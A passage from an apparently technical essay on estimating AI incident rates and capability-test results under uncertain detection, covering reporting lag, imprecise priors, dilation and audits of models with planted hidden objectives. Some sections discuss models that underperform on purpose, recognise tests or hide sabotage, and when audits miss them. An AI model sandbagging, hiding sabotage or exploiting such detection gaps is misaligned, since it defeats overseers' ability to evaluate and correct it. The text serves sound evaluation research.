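Some incidents enter the record late, so the detection rate is lower for recent months. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page defines reporting lag as the time between an incident and the first published report about it. Entry into the database takes longer still. Of the 148 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, 88 concern incidents dated before May, and 53 of those date from before 2026. Only 56 date from the three months themselves, and four have no date. Deliberate searches of older coverage explain some of the old cases, but the list also omits several late-July incidents that the editors processed after the cutoff. Because of such delays, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing.

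The reporting delay depends on the kind of incident. For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day. For self-driving incidents, the mean was 170 days, but a few very late reports account for much of that. The curve they fitted to these delays has a median of about 17 days and implies that 59 percent of eventual reports arrive within a month, 74 percent within three months and 88 percent within a year.

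Let F be the share of eventual reports that have arrived so far, so that the detection rate is dF instead of d. If the 100 million hours in the running example were spread evenly over the last 90 days, and delays followed the self-driving curve, F would be about 0.6. The detection range would fall from 0.05–0.5 to 0.03–0.3. The highest mean after three reports would rise from 0.67 to 1.0, and the rule-of-three limit for an empty record would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. This correction matters most for fast-growing products, because if use doubles every quarter, about half of all use to date falls in the latest quarter.

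Abraham and colleagues use nowcasting, which corrects recent counts with an estimated distribution of delays. Scaling up a count can't correct an empty record, because any multiple of zero is zero, so the analyst has to correct the detection rate instead, as above. The estimate of F is also uncertain, because nobody can yet have observed a delay longer than the system has existed.

Other fields have the same problem. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* that delays in a widely used database of armed conflict can bias short-term analyses and forecasts. A legal deadline shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the National Law Review explains that this period starts when the developer discovers the incident. An incident that takes a year to discover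 can therefore lawfully enter the official record more than a year after it happened.

### Starting from near-ignorance

So far the experts have set firm limits on b. An analyst who distrusts such limits might prefer to begin with no opinion, which would require satisfying two principles. The *symmetry principle* is that someone who knows nothing has no reason to favour one outcome over another. The *embedding principle* is that the probability of an event should not depend on how one divides up the alternatives. Equal probabilities violate the embedding principle, because they give harm a probability of 1/2 if the list is "harm, no harm", but 2/3 if it is "harm by error, harm by misuse, no harm". Walley proved that the only coherent model satisfying both principles is one in which the probability of every uncertain event can be anything from 0 to 1.

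Since such a vacuous model can never learn under the generalized Bayes rule, Walley proposed *near-ignorance*, in which the probability of the next event can still start anywhere from 0 to 1 but the priors share some other assumption. The best-known version is his *imprecise Dirichlet model*. With two outcomes, incident or no incident, each prior has a starting probability t for an incident and a strength s, the number of observations the prior is worth. The strength is the same for all priors, while t can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. After a incidents in n perfectly observed uses, the probability that the next use leads to an incident is

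(a + st)/(n + s)

The probability of an incident could initially lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With s = 2, three incidents in 100 uses narrow it to between 3/102 = 0.029 and 5/102 = 0.049. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2007) explains that this learning is possible because fixing s already implies an opinion about the unknown share of incidents.

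That success depends on perfect observation. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) considers a variable that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a patient is ill, and an observable signal of it, such as a test result. Let θ be the unknown share of cases in which the event occurs, and suppose the likelihood of the data is a continuous function of θ and is above zero for every θ from 0 to 1. The paper's theorem then implies that if a quantity's expected value could lie anywhere between the quantity's minimum and maximum before the data, the data do not narrow that range.

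The proof relies on the most extreme priors in the set. For any small number ε, the set contains a prior that puts all but ε of its probability on values of θ close to 1. Let c be the lowest likelihood among those values and M the highest likelihood anywhere. After the data, the ratio of the probability elsewhere to the probability near 1 is at most

εM/((1 − ε)c)

Once the data are in, c is fixed, however small, and the set contains priors with a far smaller ε. After updating, some of these priors therefore still put almost all their probability on values of θ close to 1. The same argument applies at 0.

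### A medical test that is almost never wrong

Their main example is a medical test given to n people, of whom an unknown share θ are ill. Let ε₁ be the probability that a healthy person tests positive and ε₂ the probability that an ill person tests negative. The probabilities of the two results are

P(positive) = (1 − ε₂)θ + ε₁(1 − θ)

P(negative) = ε₂θ + (1 − ε₁)(1 − θ)

If both error probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, both expressions and any product of them are above zero for every θ, so the theorem's conditions hold whatever the results. Under near-ignorance, the range for the probability that the next person is ill therefore remains 0 to 1.

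If 1,000 people take a perfect test and all are positive, then with s = 2 the lowest probability that the next person is ill is 1000/1002, or 0.998. If each kind of error instead has a probability of one in a million, the lowest probability drops to 0, because the probability of getting 1,000 positives when nobody is ill is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is still above zero. A Bayesian with a single uniform prior would get almost the same estimate from either test. Piatti and colleagues conclude that one should judge the size of an observation error against the weakness of the prior beliefs, not in absolute terms.

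The effect comes from priors that few people would hold. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, describe an observer who is nearly certain that everybody belongs to one type. When that observer meets a person who seems to belong to another, he or she naturally concludes that the observation was wrong. In one of their examples, with 35 observations and a 20 percent error rate, only priors that started above 0.99999 produce the upper probability of 1. They also show that replacing the fixed error rate with a continuous probability distribution does not restore learning.

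Predicting the next test result instead of the next illness does not solve the problem either. The probability of a positive result must lie between ε₁ and 1 − ε₂, and under near-ignorance it can still be anything in that range after the data are observed. Ignoring this restriction, applying Walley's model to the test results and then converting back to the share who are ill can give an impossible answer. With ten negative results, no positive ones and an error rate of 0.2, the upper probability of illness comes out at about −0.05.

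Most users of the model treat their observations as perfect. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify, and they leave open why it has worked well in several applications. For incident records, it would mean setting d to 1 when it may be as low as 0.05.

### Missed incidents but no false reports

The medical test makes errors in both directions. An incident record whose entries an analyst has confirmed makes only one kind, since it can miss incidents but contains no false reports. Another theorem in the 2009 paper covers this case for the imprecise Dirichlet model. For each use of the system, the probabilities are:

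| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Report | d | 0 |
| No report | 1 − d | 1 |

The upper probability of an outcome falls below 1 only after an observation that would be impossible under that outcome. An incident can be reported, and if d is below 1 it can also go unreported. Neither a report nor a missing report rules out an incident, so the upper probability that the next use leads to one stays at 1.

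The lower probability of an outcome rises above 0 only after an observation that no other outcome could have produced. A confirmed report of an incident meets this condition, so k reports in n uses raise the lower probability of an incident to at least k/(n + s). With three reports in 1,000 uses and s = 2, the lower probability is at least about 0.003. An empty record contains no such observation and leaves the estimate at the full range from 0 to 1.

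Under near-ignorance, a record of this kind can show that a system is dangerous but never that it is safe. The upper probability can be lowered only by an observation that rules out an incident, such as a clean result from an audit that would have found any incident in the uses it examined. If such an audit covered 100 uses and found nothing, the upper probability would fall to 2/102, or about 0.02. If the audit had even a tiny probability of missing an incident, the upper probability would stay at 1.

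### Can experts rule out near-certainty?

This result does not apply to the running example because none of its priors puts nearly all its probability on high incident rates. The limits on b help prevent this, but the fixed shape of 1 matters more for the upper bound. Fixing the shape restricts how confident an expert can be, as well as what the expert believes.

Setting b = a keeps the highest prior mean at 1 incident per million hours as the shape a varies. At the lowest detection rate, the posterior mean after k reports in 100 million hours is then (a + k)/(a + 5).

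| Shape a | Mean after no reports | Mean after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9998 |

If the set of priors allows every shape, the upper bound stays at 1 whatever the record contains. The experts therefore have to justify a limit on how confident a prior can be. Piatti and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which learning became possible once they excluded priors within some distance of certainty, however small, but they have difficulty justifying any particular distance. The 2005 paper adds that any such exclusion conflicts with the idea of ignorance, which requires the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1.

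For incident rates, the conflict with ignorance is easier to accept because the experts are not ignorant. A gamma prior with shape *a* and rate *b* carries as much weight as a complete record of *a* incidents in *b* million hours. Anyone who wants to include the prior with *a* = *b* = 10,000 is claiming knowledge equivalent to 10,000 observed incidents, and the others can ask where it comes from. If nobody can point to such knowledge, they have a reason to exclude that prior even if they don't find its conclusion implausible. They can also ask the expert with *b* = 100 to justify claiming knowledge equivalent to one incident in 100 million fully recorded hours.

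This defence is weaker for a new kind of harm. Some experts may be almost certain that a system cannot deceive its users on purpose, and others that it does so constantly without anyone noticing. Both may base their confidence on theory, which has no equivalent number of observed incidents. If detection may be close to impossible, a lack of reports cannot refute the second group, although confirmed reports can refute the first.

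Walley's 2002 method mixes a fixed prior with a vacuous set, so the analyst doesn't have to choose how far the priors must stay from certainty. The fixed prior keeps more than half the weight, so no member of the resulting set is close to certain unless the fixed prior is. The analyst still has to defend the fixed prior and the weight, and *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* notes that the method generally loses efficiency, meaning its conclusions are less precise than they could be.

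Once the experts have agreed to keep the shape at 1, the exact limits on b affect the upper bound much less than the lower. Letting b fall from 1 towards 0 raises the highest mean after three reports only from 0.67 to 0.8, whereas letting it rise from 100 to 10,000 lowers the lowest mean from 0.027 to 0.0004. An analyst who needs only a cautious upper figure can therefore use 0.8 without asking the experts to agree on how small or large b may be.

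## Updating on a test that may miss a capability

An incident record fills up only after people have used a system, but a developer can test for a dangerous capability before release. A test can also miss what it is looking for, so the same method applies. The *sensitivity* s of a yes-or-no evaluation is the probability of a positive result if the system has the capability. The *false-positive rate* f is the probability of a positive result if the system lacks it. (Earlier sections used these letters for other quantities.)

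Let p be the prior probability that the system has the capability. Bayes' rule gives

P(capability | positive) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

P(capability | negative) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If s and f are known only as ranges, the generalized Bayes rule applies as before. The first formula rises with s and falls with f, while the second falls with s and rises with f, so the highest and lowest values of each always occur when s and f are at the ends of their ranges.

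Suppose an expert thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the system in the running example has a capability that could cause the incidents. The testers count a result as positive only if they have watched the system complete the task, so f = 0 and a positive result shows that the system has the capability. Based on outside evidence, s is between 0.4 and 0.9. After a negative result, the probability that the system has the capability is 0.03/0.73 ≈ 0.04 if s is 0.9, and 0.18/0.88 ≈ 0.20 if s is 0.4.

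Even the least sensitive test in the range therefore lowers the probability by a third. A regulator who wanted the upper bound below 0.05 would need evidence that the sensitivity is at least 0.88. If the sensitivity could be zero, the upper bound would stay at 0.3, just as an empty record cannot lower the upper bound when incidents may be undetectable.

Most evaluations also produce some false positives, for instance when a grader misreads a transcript. If the false positive rate f is between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability that the system has the capability after a positive result is between 0.12/0.19 = 0.63 and 0.27/0.277 = 0.97. After a negative result, it is between 0.04 and 0.22, almost the same range as before. Raising f from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the false positives by ten but lowers the share of incapable systems that test negative only from 0.99 to 0.90.

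Experts may also disagree about the prior. If the prior p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 and f is again zero, a negative result leaves the probability of the capability between 0.01 and 0.38. The experts have to defend those limits, because Piatti and colleagues showed that they may learn nothing from an imperfect test if they start from near-ignorance.

### When every result widens the interval

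Now suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the sensitivity could be anything from 0.05 to 0.9. The prior is still 0.3.

| Result | Probability if s = 0.05 | Probability if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Negative | 0.31 | 0.05 |

A positive result gives an interval from 0.18 to 0.79, and a negative result gives one from 0.05 to 0.31. Both contain 0.3, so the expert's estimate becomes less precise whatever the result. This is the *dilation* that Gong and Meng found in the prisoners' puzzle.

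The odds of the capability are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A positive result multiplies these odds by s/f, and a negative result multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). If s is above f, a positive result raises the probability of the capability and a negative one lowers it. If s is below f, the reverse happens, because a capable system is then less likely to test positive than an incapable one. Dilation therefore occurs when the range for s includes values above and below f. If f also has a range, dilation occurs when at least one possible pair has s above f and at least one has s below it. The prior does not affect this condition unless it is 0 or 1.

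A sensitivity below the false-positive rate would be strange for a medical test, but it is possible when testing an AI system that underperforms on purpose. Such a system might do worse on the test than one that lacks the capability and tries its best.

### Is dilation a defect?

Under ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a single prior, free information is worth having before a decision. One objection, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, is that dilation conflicts with this result. For example, a regulator might permit release only if the highest probability of the capability is no more than 0.3. Without the test, the regulator would permit release. The highest probability is 0.79 after a positive result and 0.31 after a negative one, so the regulator would forbid release either way. A developer who knew this would have good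 reason not to run the test, even if it were free.

However, the regulator's two refusals rely on incompatible assumptions, because the figure of 0.79 assumes a sensitive test and the figure of 0.31 assumes an insensitive one. For any single sensitivity s, the two posteriors average to the prior of 0.3 when weighted by how often each result occurs. If s is 0.9, a positive result has probability 0.34 and the posteriors are 0.79 after a positive result and 0.05 after a negative one. If s is 0.05, they are 0.18 and 0.31. In Lim's policy example, likewise, no single prior could produce the worst cases after both results.

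A regulator can avoid the problem by deciding before the test how to act on each possible result, choosing the plan with the best worst case over all sensitivities. One such plan is to ignore the result, so a free test cannot make the best plan worse. But the regulator must then stick to the plan after seeing the result, even if another action looks better under the new bounds.

Gong and Meng trace dilation to what the model leaves unspecified, and one of their examples makes the wide interval look reasonable. Two patients join a trial that randomly gives one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, the first patient has a probability of 1/2 of improving more than the second. Once the patients know who has which treatment, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because nothing is assumed about which treatment is better. The initial 1/2 came from the random assignment,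 not from knowledge about the treatments. Similarly, the expert's 0.3 was not based on knowledge of how capable systems behave under test, and the test result is useful only to someone who has that knowledge.

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two possible remedies, changing the updating rule and restricting the sets of probabilities. Changing the rule does not work well here. Dempster's rule gives 0.79 after a positive result and 0.31 after a negative one, so the probability rises either way. The geometric rule gives 0.18 and 0.05, so it falls either way. Both rules expose the analyst to the sure loss that the prisoner suffered.

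*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as a reason to study rules that can do the opposite and narrow the interval after every result. The generalized Bayes rule cannot do this for a test with finitely many results. Under the distribution that gives the capability its highest prior probability, the posteriors average to that prior, so at least one of them is at least as high.

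Restricting the set works if evidence supports it. An analyst who can show that capable systems test positive at least as often as incapable ones can exclude every s below 0.1. A positive result then gives 0.3 to 0.79 and a negative one 0.05 to 0.3, so a positive result never lowers the estimate and a negative one never raises it. The restriction would be easy to defend for a simple knowledge quiz, but much harder for a system that may recognise the test.

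It is often easier to lower the false-positive rate. If the testers check each positive result by hand and bring f down to 0.01, the whole sensitivity range from 0.05 to 0.9 lies above f. A positive result then gives 0.68 to 0.97 and a negative one 0.04 to 0.29. The dilation has disappeared although nobody has learned anything new about the sensitivity. (The checking must not reject many genuine positives, since that would lower s.)

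Dilation seems to reflect the evidence accurately when that evidence leaves open whether a positive result counts for or against the capability. It's also a useful warning, because an analyst can calculate before running a test whether both results would widen the interval and, if so, improve the test first.

### Repeated tests and shared causes of failure

If one negative result is not enough, evaluators can test again. The test in the earlier example has no false positives and a sensitivity between 0.4 and 0.9. In the worst case, a capable system passes one test undetected with probability 0.6. If the tests are independent, it passes five with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078, and the upper bound on the probability of the capability falls from 0.20 after one negative result to 0.03 after five.

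That calculation is wrong if the five tests share a cause of failure. The evaluators may be poor at *elicitation*, which means getting a system to show what it can do. The system may recognise that it is being tested, or it may underperform on purpose. If a single cause makes all five tests miss, the last four add no information and the upper bound stays at 0.20.

Without any knowledge of how the misses are related, an analyst can still set limits, as with the stages of reporting. If X and Y are two events with known probabilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the bounds

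max{0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1} ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min{P(X), P(Y)}

If two tests each miss a capability with probability 0.6, the chance that both miss it is between 0.2 and 0.6. After two negative results, the probability of the capability is therefore between 0.08 and 0.20, compared with 0.13 if the tests are independent. With five tests, the lower limit on the chance that all miss drops to zero, but the upper limit remains 0.6. Adding more tests therefore does not lower the 0.20 upper limit on the probability of the capability unless there is evidence that the tests fail for different reasons.

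Partial dependence between tests is probably more common than full dependence or full independence. Let c be the share of capable systems that no test of this kind can detect, and let the tests be independent for the rest. In the table, the overall sensitivity of a single test stays at 0.4.

| Undetectable share c | Chance that all five tests miss | Probability of the capability after five negatives | After unlimited negatives |
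|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Even an undetectable share of 0.1 doubles the probability that the capability is present after five negative results. The last column is pc/(pc + 1 − p), which depends on c but not on the sensitivity of a single test. Repeating the test removes the uncertainty due to chance misses but not the uncertainty about c, much as more exposure does not remove the uncertainty about the detection rate.

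Repeating a test also produces more false alarms. If f is 0.1 and the tests are independent, an incapable system has a 41 percent chance of at least one positive result in five tests. With a sensitivity of 0.4, a positive result on a single test raises the probability of the capability from 0.3 to 0.63, but learning only that at least one of five tests was positive raises it to 0.49. Learning that exactly one of the five was positive lowers it from 0.3 to 0.25, because a capable system would probably have produced more. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of tests they ran as well as the positive results.

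### Measuring sensitivity with planted properties

To measure how often a test misses a property, researchers need systems that they know have it. They usually train a hidden property into a model, then ask people or AI agents who do not know what it is to find it. Most of these studies plant a behaviour or a goal rather than a capability, so their hit rates apply to capability tests only by analogy.

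Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran an early study of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that study detected the hidden objective. The observed sensitivity is 0.75, but the exact 95 percent interval for three successes in four attempts runs from 0.19 to 0.99. If the true sensitivity were 0.19, three or more of the four teams would still succeed about 2.5 percent of the time. All four teams examined the same objective, so adding more teams would not have shown how well people find other objectives.

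Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat a search once they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used AI agents. An agent that investigated the model from the earlier study found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when an outer process pooled the findings of many agents. Four independent attempts with a 13 percent chance each would produce at least one success 43 percent of the time, so the pooled agents did no better than four independent ones would have. The agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, which could make them fail together. The outer process also had to recognise the right answer, and may sometimes have missed it. Another agent, which held many probing conversations with each model, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the conversations it flagged.

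In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a later test of Anthropic's own audit, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work without training them to hide it. A researcher working with an automated agent had two hours to tell them from two benign models and classified all five correctly. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations obscured this evidence. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole procedure, including the person who reads the output.

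The following table gives exact 95 percent intervals for the sensitivity, calculated from these counts. The last column uses the lower end of each interval, a prior of 0.3 and no false positives.

| Search | Hits | Interval for the sensitivity | Highest probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, 2025 | 3 of 4 | 0.19 to 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic, conversation agent | 7 of 10 | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0.22 |
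| Treutlein and colleagues, person with agent | 3 of 3 | 0.29 to 1 | 0.23 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 0.01 to 0.91 | 0.30 |

A perfect score on three saboteurs thus leaves a higher upper bound than seven hits in ten.

In a much larger study, Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, in each of 56 models. They gave an AI agent 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The worst additional tool lowered this to 22.3 percent and the best raised it to 58.0 percent. The training method mattered about as much, with average success rates ranging from 22.2 percent for the hardest type of model to 51.3 percent for the easiest.

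The agent's misses cluster by behaviour. Using conversation alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but in one type of model it identified scepticism towards AI regulation in only 1 of 16. An analyst who assumed 16 independent attempts at the average hit rate would estimate a 0.09 percent chance of missing a behaviour in all of them. At a hit rate of 1 in 16, that chance is 36 percent. Changing the tool helped far more than repetition would have, since with each of four other tools the agent identified the same scepticism in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. A varied set of tests may therefore justify assuming a smaller undetectable share than a long series of similar ones.

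These studies provide less evidence about false positives. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. A real auditor with ten guesses would have at least nine false leads for a model with one hidden behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues tested two benign models and flagged neither, which is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 0.84. The sensitivity of their test could plausibly be as low as 0.29, so five correct answers out of five do not quite rule out dilation, although a test with such poor error rates would be very unlikely to get all five right.

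*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that a blind auditor's false positives depended on the prompt. The auditor was distracted mainly by a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could plausibly fit most models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate underperformance in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their blind team at first classified one of five models correctly, flagging all three benign ones, and later classified two of five correctly. The researchers consider the sample too small for estimating detection rates. In the first round, the false-positive rate was at least as high as the hit rate, so the condition for dilation can arise in practice.

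### Do the hit rates carry over to natural properties?

A planted property might be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a property by training a finished model on a small, specialised dataset, which can leave obvious traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not be representative of those in real models.

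Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects whether it is found. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, in small models by several methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An AI tool that interprets a model's internal activity identified the quirk in 41.1 percent of cases on average after direct training, but in only 16.3 percent after a less direct method. A method designed to imitate ordinary training also tended to make quirks harder to find. No ranking of the other methods held for all quirks and models, so a hit rate from one planting method is weak evidence even about the same quirk planted another way.

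If planted properties are easier to find than natural ones, the hit rate for planted properties is an upper bound on the hit rate for natural ones. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that plants simple decision rules in models, uses this reasoning to argue that its negative results are informative, because methods that struggle in this easier setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

But planting a property can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Pando's models and found that the original training had damaged their general conversation and made their written reasoning unnatural. They retrained models to follow the same rules with less damage. At least one of the nine tools they ran improved most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. Some failures to find planted rules may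 therefore be due to damage to the models, so the hit rate on such models is not a firm upper limit.

Failures on planted properties are still more informative than successes, because a researcher can check whether a model is damaged and retrain it, but nobody can check how closely a planted property resembles an unknown natural one. In particular, success with saboteurs that do not hide gives little assurance about models that do. Treutlein and colleagues suggest future work on models that notice when they are being evaluated.

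An analyst who borrows a measured hit rate should therefore extend its range, mainly downwards. The two planting methods in Szablewski and colleagues' study differed by a factor of 2.5, which gives a rough idea of how far. Dividing the lower end of the 0.4 to 0.9 sensitivity range by 2.5 gives 0.16. With a prior of 0.3 and no false positives, this lower sensitivity raises the upper bound on the probability that the capability is present only from 0.20 to 0.26 after one negative result, but from 0.03 to 0.15 after five independent negatives.

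## Comparing two periods or two systems

Regulators often need to know whether a system has become safer since last year, or whether it is safer than a rival, more than they need to know its incident rate. These comparisons can be easier than estimating the rate itself because an unknown detection rate cancels out of the ratio if it is the same for both periods or systems.

Suppose the system in the running example stays in use for a second year of 100 million hours, and this year brings six reports instead of three. Let λ₁ and d₁ be the incident rate and detection rate in the first year, and λ₂ and d₂ those in the second. The report rates are 0.03 and 0.06 per million hours, so, leaving chance aside for a moment,

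λ₂/λ₁ = (0.06/d₂)/(0.03/d₁) = 2 × d₁/d₂

If d₁ and d₂ are equal, the incident rate has doubled, whether one incident in two reaches the record or one in twenty.

Separate intervals for the two years would hide this. With the experts' priors, the posterior means run from 0.027 to 0.67 in the first year and from 0.047 to 1.17 in the second. The intervals overlap almost entirely, and dividing each end of the second by the opposite end of the first gives ratios from 0.07 to 44. But an expert who starts both years from the same prior has means of 4/(b + 100d) and 7/(b + 100d), so their ratio is 7/4 for every b and every d that is the same in both years. The analyst therefore has to compute the ratio for each pair of b and d before finding the lowest and highest values.

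A constant d also cancels from the calculation of chance. Given nine reports in all, each one falls in the second year with probability

λ₂d₂E₂/(λ₁d₁E₁ + λ₂d₂E₂)

With equal exposure and a constant detection rate d, the probability that a given report comes from the second period is R/(1 + R), where R is λ₂/λ₁. If three reports are followed by six, the exact 95 percent interval for this probability is 0.30 to 0.93, which puts R between 0.43 and 12. Nine reports are too few to exclude a fall by half. Thirty reports followed by sixty would put R between about 1.3 and 3.1, even if we knew nothing about d except that it was constant.

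A constant chance of reporting cancels when one rate is divided by the other, and so do duplicates if the average number of entries per incident stays the same. A constant rate of false reports does not cancel, because it adds the same amount to both rates. If the reported rates are 0.03 and 0.06 per million hours and false reports arrive at 0.01 per million hours, the genuine report rates are 0.02 and 0.05, and the incident rate has risen by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.

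A change in the mix of incidents can also distort the comparison, even if the detection rate for each type stays the same. The system described earlier had 10 grave incidents and 990 minor ones, and the record included 60 percent of the grave incidents and 1 percent of the minor ones. If the number of minor incidents halves, total incidents fall by almost 50 percent, but recorded incidents fall by only 31 percent.

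### How much the detection rate can change

If the chance d that an incident is reported can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 in each year, the ratio d₁/d₂ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. A doubling of reports from year 1 to year 2 is then compatible with anything from a fivefold fall in the incident rate to a twentyfold rise.

| Largest change in d between the years | Ratio of incident rates | Same, allowing for chance (3 and 6 reports) |
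|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.43 to 12 |
| A factor of 1.5 | 1.3 to 3 | 0.28 to 19 |
| A factor of 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.21 to 25 |
| A factor of 10 (anywhere in the range) | 0.2 to 20 | 0.04 to 124 |

A higher report rate shows that a system has become more dangerous only if the report rate grew by a larger factor than the detection rate could have. If the detection rate could have at most doubled, the report rate must more than double. Without that limit, the report rate would have to grow more than tenfold.

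An analyst may have good evidence about how much d has changed but none about how low it is, or the reverse. In the third row of the table, the detection range is still 0.05 to 0.5, so the level of the incident rate is as uncertain as before. The limit on change also becomes less useful over time. If d can change by a factor of two each year, it can change by a factor of four in two years and eight in three. After four years the factor is 16, which is more than the tenfold range allows, so only the range still restricts d.

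Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than absolute figures because stable biases cancel out under a fixed measurement protocol. For AI incidents, stability is a strong assumption. Trout and colleagues, who plot a ratio of incidents to usage for frontier AI, described two influences that move detection in opposite directions as AI becomes familiar. A new reporting law or an editor's search can also change detection within months. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55 percent between 2024 and 2025. If its detection rate also rose by 55 percent, the actual number of incidents did not change, and the rate per use fell because use grew.

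### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on a case in which the press record can be compared with a separate estimate of harm. The exposure consists of conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or fails to discourage them.

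No source publishes either number, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial figures. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all US chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's published evaluations to estimate the share of undesired responses at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

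| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.57, of its earlier level. (The paper inverts the fraction, printing "3/1.7 = 0.55".) More conversations went wrong in 2025, but any given conversation was less likely to go wrong.

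The framework sorts such results by two trends, one in exposure and one in harm per exposure. *Mitigating* means exposure is growing while harm per exposure is not, and *Escalating* means harm per exposure is growing while exposure is not shrinking. *Concentrating* and *Receding* are the corresponding categories for falling exposure. If either trend is within about 5 percent of flat, the result is *Unclassifiable*. To allow for uncertainty, the analyst gives each of the four estimates a factor u, chosen so that the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A computer then draws many sets of four values from these distributions and counts how often each category comes up.

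With a factor of 2 for both harm estimates and 1.5 for both exposure estimates, the weights were 58.6 percent for Mitigating, 31.6 percent for Unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for Escalating. These inputs and the 5 percent band alone would give about 82, 4 and 14 percent, so the classifier must be labelling more draws Unclassifiable for some other reason. In both sets of weights, Mitigating is about six times as probable as Escalating.

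Drawing the four values independently also doesn't account for how Mengesha and colleagues made the estimates. They multiplied exposure by the share of undesired responses to get harm, so a mistake in the number of users or in the 0.15 percent changes harm and exposure by the same proportion and cancels out of harm per conversation. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from the fall in that share, from 60 percent in 2024 to an average of 33 percent in 2025.

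The shares come from OpenAI alone, whose part of the market shrank from about 80 to 60 percent over the two years, so the fall may be smaller across all platforms. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other platforms, where responses had not improved, the overall share would be 42 percent, still well below 60. Even if every such conversation on the other platforms had gone wrong, the share would be 56 percent. A change in measurement could also explain the fall, for instance if the newer models' failures were subtler and OpenAI's evaluations missed more of them, but the change would have to be large. The shares for August to December 2025 average about 12 percent. If the evaluations had caught these failures at only half the rate they would have in the older models, the average for 2025 would rise from 33 to about 40 percent. The apparent improvement would disappear only if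 they had caught them at about a fifth of that rate. Mengesha and colleagues assume that the measurement stayed consistent, and they repeat OpenAI's warning that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for rare events.

The yearly totals also don't show that the estimated monthly number of harmful conversations rose about fivefold from January 2024 to July 2025, then fell back to about its starting level by December 2025. The January 2024 estimate is based on 34 million weekly users and a 60 percent share of undesired responses, and the December 2025 estimate on 243 million users and an 8 percent share. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect such changes within a period.

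### What the self-harm figures suggest about detection

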